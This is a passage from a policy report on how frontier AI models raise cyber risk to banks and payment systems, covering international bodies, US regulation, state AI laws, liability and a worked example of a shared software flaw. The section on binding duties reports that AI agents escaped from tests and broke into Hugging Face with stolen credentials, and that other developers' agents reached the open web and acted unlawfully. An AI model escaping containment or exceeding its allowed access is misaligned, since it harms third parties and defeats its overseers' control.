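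None of these deadlines ensures that the Central Bank of Kenya learns what the French supervisor knows. The French supervisor may not know that any Kenyan bank uses the software, and confidentiality laws limit what the supervisor can disclose about a bank. American rules require the company to warn its American bank customers, but its foreign customers depend on their contracts for a warning.

To make such reports easier to combine, the FSB published a common format in April 2025, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, which authorities may adopt. If all four banks named the supplier in the same field, officials could quickly see that the four incidents were one attack, provided they were willing to exchange the reports. Requiring the company to warn all its customers at the same time, in every country, would probably protect the Kenyan bank sooner than any exchange between governments.

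The banks would then disconnect from the company, and each would decide when it was safe to reconnect. If the French bank waited for an independent inspection and the American bank did not, payments between them could remain blocked for days after the company repaired its software.

### The G7, the BIS and the IMF

The G7 is a smaller group than the G20, and its members, all rich democracies, already share a good deal of intelligence. Its Cyber Expert Group advises their finance ministers and central bank governors. In a statement on AI, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged countries to follow developments, work with companies and academics, and deal with new risks early. The statement came out six months before Mythos Preview and made few specific requests. The group's exercises may be more useful. In April 2024, it ran one in which the G7's financial authorities practised their joint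 response to a large cyberattack on financial institutions in all seven countries.

The BIS mainly contributes research and training. In their September 2026 paper on policy responses, Crisanto and colleagues call frontier models a game changer for attackers but see significant opportunities for defence, such as faster detection of intruders. Through Project Raven, the BIS is also developing AI tools to help authorities assess how well a country's financial system could withstand an attack.

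The most detailed plan comes from the IMF note by Adrian and colleagues, who recommend seven actions to national authorities.

| Action | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Update the monitoring of cyber risk | Include attacks on many firms at once, and track dependence on shared services |
| Oversee AI and cloud suppliers more closely | Find out which suppliers many firms share and whether firms could replace them |
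| Coordinate with other sectors | Plan together with energy, telecoms and transport |
| Expand exercises | Test the effect of a long outage on banks' cash and capital as well as on their computers |
| Standardise reports of attacks | Use the same terms and thresholds in different countries |
| Coordinate the governance of AI internationally | Make safety tests comparable and agree on basic safeguards |
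| Build the capacity to monitor frontier AI | Give supervisors and banks enough money and specialists |

A country can begin five of these actions on its own, and only common reporting standards and the governance of AI require agreement with other countries. In April, for instance, Canada's bank supervisor published a bulletin on frontier AI that relied on its existing guidelines, according to Wealth Professional. Countries that face the same threat may adopt similar defences even without an international agreement.

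The exercises are probably the best value. If a test covered only computers, banks might learn that they could restore payments in three days, but not that some of them would run out of cash on the second day. Adrian and colleagues also want central banks to plan how they would lend during a cyberattack that might also affect their own systems.

### Countries with fewer defences

Banks in poorer countries run much of the same software as banks in rich ones, so a flaw in a shared program exposes both. Adrian and colleagues argue that poorer countries have less money for defence, fewer specialist supervisors and less access to frontier models. Their banks also rely more on small suppliers for specially written financial software, and these suppliers can be slow to patch it. Even when a large software maker supplies a patch promptly, a bank with few technicians may install it late.

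The argument rests mostly on reasoning, because the note has no figures comparing how fast banks in different countries install patches. The Bangladesh theft fits the argument, since investigators found that the central bank's network had no firewall. But Adrian and colleagues think AI is less effective against unusual, custom software, and a bank can partly make up for slow patching with other controls, such as closer checks on payments.

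They recommend that poorer countries use their limited computing power to search for vulnerabilities in the software behind payment systems and other financial market infrastructures. The IMF can help through training and its regular reviews of countries' financial systems. But even with training, supervisors need enough staff to look for problems, and banks need to be able to afford the repairs.

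Rich countries have their own reasons to pay for some of this. The thieves in 2016 broke into a bank in Dhaka to take money from an account in New York. Better defences in Dhaka would have protected the New York payment system from forged orders that looked genuine.

### Secrecy, rivalry and missing authority

Bailey wrote that the risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). That is a good argument for cooperation, but governments also have reasons to keep what they know to themselves.

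The United States keeps its test of models' hacking ability secret, so a supervisor in India or Germany cannot compare the American results with Britain's. Sharing unrepaired flaws with all members of the Financial Stability Board would be riskier than sharing test results, because several members spy on one another. The US National Security Agency could use the flaws for spying, and since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days.

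Export controls, such as the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, work against Bailey's wish for models to be released safely worldwide. A government that regards a model as a military asset has little reason to give other countries a say in its release.

The rivalry between the United States and China may be less of an obstacle in finance than elsewhere. Both belong to the G20 and the FSB. In Asheville, China objected to four paragraphs of the statement, none of them about AI, although the passages on AI committed members to little. Large Chinese banks make payments in dollars and American banks have customers in China, so both countries would lose from a long failure of the payment system. Emergency contacts and a common format for reports would help both without requiring either to give up an advantage. An agreement to hold back powerful models would be far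 harder to reach, because each side would need to know that the other was not secretly using its own.

Even if the G20 agreed on everything else, its finance officials would have little authority over AI developers. Adrian and colleagues describe the governance of frontier AI as "largely voluntary and developer-led". In August the FSB was still considering what it could do within its mandate. It could encourage supervisors in all its member countries to have banks ask AI suppliers for the same security terms. A developer would find this shared request harder to refuse than a request from one bank, but it would only influence developers who want banks as customers.

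## Who should be responsible for AI security: the positions

Financial authorities have little power over AI developers, and politicians disagree about whether anyone should have more. Some want cooperation with developers to stay voluntary, while others want binding rules. Other proposals would rely on the existing duties of banks and their suppliers, make companies pay for damage their products help to cause, or have governments provide tests and defensive tools. A government could combine most of these approaches, because they deal with different tasks.

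### Who does each task

In the table, "now" marks those who do a task today, and "best" marks those who seem best placed to do it. The finance authority can be a ministry, a central bank or a supervisor.

| Task | AI developer | Software maker | Bank | Finance authority | Security agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on a model's release | Now; best for most models | | | | Best for the most dangerous models |
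| Test the model | Now | | | Best for risks to payments | Now; best for hacking skill |
| Find flaws | Now | Now; best for its products | Now; best for its own programs | | Now |
| Repair software | | Now; best for its products | Now; best for its own programs | | |
| Install patches | | Now; best for services it runs | Now; best for the rest | | |
| Restore service | | Now; best for services it runs | Now; best for its own systems | Now; best for central payment systems | |
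| Bear losses | Disputed | Disputed | Now | Last resort | |

Those who now handle repairs, patches and recovery are also best placed to do so, although many are slow. The dispute is mostly about other tasks. A developer knows its model better than anyone but earns money by selling it, so a security agency is better placed to judge the few models that might be too dangerous to release. Nobody has measured whether a model can disrupt payments once it is inside a bank's systems, and finance authorities could help design tests for this. Customers also bear some losses, especially businesses whose payments arrive late.

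### Voluntary cooperation

Scott Bessent defended the voluntary approach before the Senate Finance Committee on 3 June 2026, the day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, warned him that a purely voluntary regime "will put our banking system at risk".

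Warner also called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent answered that the only change was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, down from 90 days to 30. But the White House reportedly also cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30. Warner insisted that the draft had been "stronger than strictly voluntary" on industry's part in cyber security. He then turned to AI agents, which he wants to have strong duties to act in customers' interests. Asked whether he agreed, Bessent said that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety".

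The best argument for Bessent's position is speed. Developers are the first to learn what a new model can do, and they can tell officials within days. Congress might take a year to write a rule, and the models would have changed by then. Companies may also share more when they do not fear punishment for what they disclose. OpenAI let the government review GPT-6 Astra before release although no federal law required it.

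The order does direct the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. But prosecutors can do little about attackers in countries that refuse to extradite them.

Voluntary restraint works only if nearly every leading developer takes part. If five companies have equally capable models and four hold theirs back for 30 days, attackers can still use the fifth company's model. That company also wins customers from the other four, so each company has a reason not to wait. Government pressure can reduce this problem, but banks cannot rely on pressure that officials apply in private and can drop at any time.

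### Binding duties on developers

On 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and other US jurisdictions, asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, warning of a threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they based much of their case on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out with stolen credentials after escaping from a test. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had reached the open web and acted dangerously and unlawfully.

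The attorneys general blame reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving its goal and penalises failure. They argue that this leads models to take reckless measures to finish a task. They want Congress to provide for:

- federal oversight of safety tests, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks;
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings;
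- experienced people in charge of safety decisions, free from pressure to maximise profit;
- international cooperation on the pace of AI development;
- continued force for state laws, and power for state officials to enforce federal ones.

Publishing the findings would probably help banks most, because outsiders now depend largely on what developers choose to disclose. Getting all countries to move at the same pace would be hardest.

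A binding rule would also solve the problem of the fifth company, at least within the United States, because no developer could gain customers by skipping the tests. One precaution by a developer can also protect thousands of banks that would otherwise have to react separately. *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, who signed the letter, objects to leaving AI companies to police themselves.

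The July incidents are good evidence that developers need to contain their agents better during tests. They are weaker evidence about attacks on banks, where the known attackers used models already available. Tyson (2026) reports in *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI* that a bill introduced in the Senate the day before the letter would go much further and pause AI research until a new federal department exists to regulate it.

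Adrian and colleagues support stronger oversight for a different reason. They consider developers' safety policies, published test reports and access restrictions useful, but do not think these can replace formal, internationally coordinated oversight when a failure could endanger the financial system. They also warn governments against relying mainly on restricting models, because the same abilities will spread. So their argument supports binding oversight of developers only alongside better defences at banks.

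The main objection to binding rules is that they would restrain American developers while attackers downloaded Chinese models. A rule could also take good tools away from defenders, as the June order against Anthropic's models did. Clear criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal would reduce the risk to defenders, but no American law can do much to stop attackers from using Chinese models.

### What developers want

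Most large developers accept some regulation but want to choose who writes it. Carrier Management (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called for national standards in place of 50 sets of state rules. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, responded that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations". National rules would save developers from repeating compliance work for different states, but would leave the public less protected if they were weaker than the state laws they replaced.

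Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but it backed California's law in 2025 because it did not want to wait for Congress. After the June suspension, it asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process. OpenAI accepted a government review of GPT-5.6 but objected to making such access controls permanent. Both companies therefore accept that a government may sometimes delay a release. Neither company's position settles who should pay if someone uses a released model to steal from a bank.

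### Laws that already bind developers

Four laws already regulate developers of the most capable models, although parts of the three American state laws take effect only in 2027 or 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares those three.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
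| Computing operations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
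| Harm to the financial system | Partly covered, as disruption of critical infrastructure | Covered only in extreme cases | Covered only in extreme cases | Covered only in extreme cases |

The state laws require developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies. The law turned those companies' voluntary promises into legal duties.

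These laws do not let a state reject a model as too dangerous. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them. It adds that California and New York have no clear way yet to check whether a developer follows its own framework, a gap that the Illinois audits should help to fill. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that a national law needs more than transparency.

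The state laws concern "catastrophic risk", and the definition does not mention the financial system. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits the term to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

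An AI agent that broke into a clearing house on its own and destroyed assets worth $2 billion would meet this definition. The attacks described so far would probably not, because their known losses were too small and people directed at least some of them. It is unclear whether a few minutes of human review, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, would count as meaningful oversight. If thieves used one flaw to take $60 million from each of 20 banks, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident with losses of $1.2 billion or 20 separate incidents.

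The definition fits a payment outage even less well. Suppose an attack delays $20 billion in payments for three days, after which all the money arrives. At an interest rate of 4% a year, the delay costs the recipients about

$$\$20\text{ billion}\times 0.04\times\frac{3}{365}\approx \$6.6\text{ million}.$$

That is less than 1% of the legal threshold. The definition counts lost property, but late payments can also start a financial crisis, and this delay could cause the kind of liquidity strain that worries the ESRB.

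Even when an incident qualifies, California's developers report it to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The office may pass the report to federal agencies but does not have to tell a bank supervisor. In New York, the office that will oversee developers is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. It could therefore notice a risk to banks sooner than an emergency office would, but the law it enforces has the same narrow definition.

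The EU AI Act is broader and requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These incidents include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which can include banks and payment systems. An outage that ends after two days might not count as irreversible. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act requires its signatories to assess risks including cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

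The fines also differ greatly. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million under the EU law, but $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. It could treat the Illinois fine as a minor business cost, though a public finding that it broke a safety law might hurt it more.

PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes how state attorneys general also use older consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against harmful uses of AI. These laws could help customers whom a company has misled or whose data it has mishandled, but they were not written to keep payment systems running.

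### Relying on banks and their suppliers

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, puts more emphasis on banks. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that on 29 September she called for banks' boards and managers to take an active part in preventing cyber incidents, and for supervision to reflect each bank's size and complexity. The ECB took a similar view in July when it based its demands on banks' existing duties under DORA.

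An advantage of this approach is that patched systems and clean backups help protect a bank whether the attacker uses an American AI model, a Chinese one or none at all. Supervisors can also start immediately, without a new law. In South Korea, where regulators found missing patches and unsupported systems, better enforcement of ordinary security rules might have prevented some of the break-ins.

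The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also gives software makers firmer duties. Since September 2026, they have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must also handle flaws properly and provide security updates for as long as they support the product. Volunteers who maintain open-source code without selling it are mostly exempt, so a bank that uses their code still cannot compel anyone to fix it.

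American supervision has other gaps. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, has been unable to examine their technology suppliers since a temporary power expired at the end of 2001, although other bank regulators can examine many such suppliers. The American Banker article *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) also contrasts the attorneys general's demands with the conduct of federal banking agencies, whose guidance that year had left out agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Banks may soon use such systems to search their networks for flaws.

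### The House hearing of 1 December

Supervisors also need enough staff to enforce existing duties. In her opening statement, Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, accused four regulators of laying off bank examiners and rolling back safeguards while attacks were increasing (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard had recently confirmed data breaches at their suppliers, and the breach of FinCEN followed days later.

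Waters also blamed Republicans in Congress for blocking AI safeguards and refusing to protect credit unions from risks at their suppliers. She warned that the law protecting firms that share information about attacks could expire in December if Republicans don't renew it.

The regulators defended themselves mainly in reply to Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican who raised public worries about government databases. Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, pointed to a new head of information security and a new technology chief from the banking industry. He said the office was also looking critically at its public websites. John Crews of the NCUA said its security audits had "gone well" and its proposed 2027 budget included substantial new spending on cyber security. Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said his agency was "very focused" on changing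 threats.

Bowman came closest to discussing bank supervision, saying the Federal Reserve was working "very closely" with the industry to understand how firms use AI models to find and patch flaws. But in FedScoop's account, none of the four answered the charge about examiners.

New staff and bigger budgets may help, but they do not show that an agency's systems are secure. Waters gave no evidence in her statement that having fewer examiners had led to any of the breaches. Even a full staff would not necessarily have found suppliers' security failures, especially where regulators cannot inspect the supplier. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Waters promised that the committee would no longer "turn a blind eye to cyber threats".

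### Making companies pay for losses

Liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent harm without officials having to specify how. In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration proposed holding software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and protecting those that followed good security practices from liability. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that AI developers should face strict liability in some cases, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

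Suppose a software maker could spend $10 million to remove a group of errors, saving 100 banks an average of $500,000 each in expected losses, or $50 million in total. The work is worth doing, but if contracts limit the maker's expected payments for those losses to $2 million, it does better by leaving the errors in place. If it had to pay the full $50 million, it would remove them.

Software contracts commonly limit how much a supplier must pay if its product fails. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike for about $500 million after the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, and CrowdStrike said its contract limited any payment to a few million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let much of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. A bank could make a similar claim against a supplier, but would face years in court.

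Europe's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product if the maker puts it on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the maker was careless. Banks cannot claim, and purely financial losses are not covered, so the rules would do little for victims of a payment outage. Latham & Watkins note that only the state's attorney general can sue under the Illinois law, so it does not help victims recover money either.

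AI developers would be harder to hold liable for losses than software makers. The software maker wrote the flawed code, while the developer's model is one of several tools a criminal may have used. In South Korea the attacker used models from more than one company. If any of them could have done the same job, a court would struggle to decide whose model caused the loss. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, the victims might never find out which model it was.

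A company also cannot pay more than it has. If there is a 1% chance that its model will cause $100 billion in losses, the expected harm is $1 billion. A company worth $20 billion would lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million, and it has too little reason to be careful. Weil proposes requiring insurance and letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters. Insurers would then have to price a risk with almost no past losses to study.

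Liability makes most sense for commercial software makers that ignore known errors or delay fixing them without good reason. Holding volunteers liable would probably lead many to stop maintaining code that banks depend on.

### Public tests and tools

Governments could instead pay for some of the work that companies neglect because others share the benefit, such as testing models and repairing shared code. For this reason, Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS support coordinated searches for flaws. The Federation of American Scientists wants publicly funded research centres to assess models, as AISI already does in Britain.

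Public money can also produce defensive tools. The US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in August 2025. In the final round, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average, and teams released their systems for anyone to use. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency instead pays people to maintain important open-source programs.

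Public tools would most help small banks and volunteer maintainers, who can least afford their own. But attackers can also use a free program that finds flaws, and maintainers still have to check the patches it writes. Governments can also cut funding or keep results secret. Senator Budd's request that CAISI be allowed to publish its findings shows how quickly a government tester can become less useful to the public.

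Unless governments build their own frontier models, they can test a model early only if its developer consents or a law requires the developer to cooperate. Government testing therefore adds to the other approaches and cannot replace them.

### One flaw in most banks

A single example makes the differences between these positions easier to see. Suppose that on 1 March a researcher uses a commercially available AI model to find a flaw in a database program that most banks run, and reports it to the program's maker. The maker releases a patch on 31 March. By the next day, attackers have used the patch to build an exploit. On 4 April they break into 12 banks that are still testing the patch.

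| Actor | When it knew about the flaw | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Perhaps 1 March, from its records of the researcher's requests | Block the attackers on 1 April, if they used its model |
| Software maker | 1 March | Write the patch faster, or tell customers how to protect themselves until it was ready |
| Banks | 31 March | Patch the most exposed machines at once and restrict access to the rest |
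| Finance authority | 31 March, unless someone told it earlier | Urge banks to hurry and prepare to lend to those in trouble |
| Security agency | 31 March, unless someone told it earlier | Publish a temporary defence and watch for attacks |

The maker had 30 days when almost nobody else knew about the flaw, but the banks' four days came after it was public. Pre-release tests might have shown that the model was good at finding flaws, but probably would not have revealed this one. Blocking the researcher would have made matters worse, because the flaw would have remained for someone else to find.

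Suppose the attack causes $900 million in losses. The banks spend $500 million on investigations and repairs and refund $100 million stolen from customers. Businesses lose another $300 million because their payments are late. If the maker's contracts cap its liability at $2 million per bank, the losses are divided as follows.

| Who pays | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | $576 million | 64% |
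| Businesses with late payments | $300 million | 33% |
| Software maker | $24 million | 3% |
| AI developer | Nothing | 0% |

The state AI laws would probably not apply, because the losses are below $1 billion and people directed the attack. Voluntary sharing would have helped if the maker had warned banks in March, though a wider warning could have leaked. Supervisors could have helped most directly by requiring banks to patch exposed machines within two days. A public laboratory that tested the patch for all banks could have made that deadline much safer to meet.

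Stronger liability would move some of the cost to the maker if a court found 30 days too slow. That is far from certain, since 30 days is well within the 90 that researchers have traditionally allowed. Even if the businesses could sue the maker, they would still have gone without their money in April.

The answer changes if the attackers find the flaw first, because the software's maker, the banks and the authorities know nothing until the attack begins. The AI model's developer might notice suspicious requests and cut the attackers off, so duties to monitor users and report threats could make a real difference. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see them. The banks then have to detect the intruders, contain them and recover, and will probably bear most of the loss.
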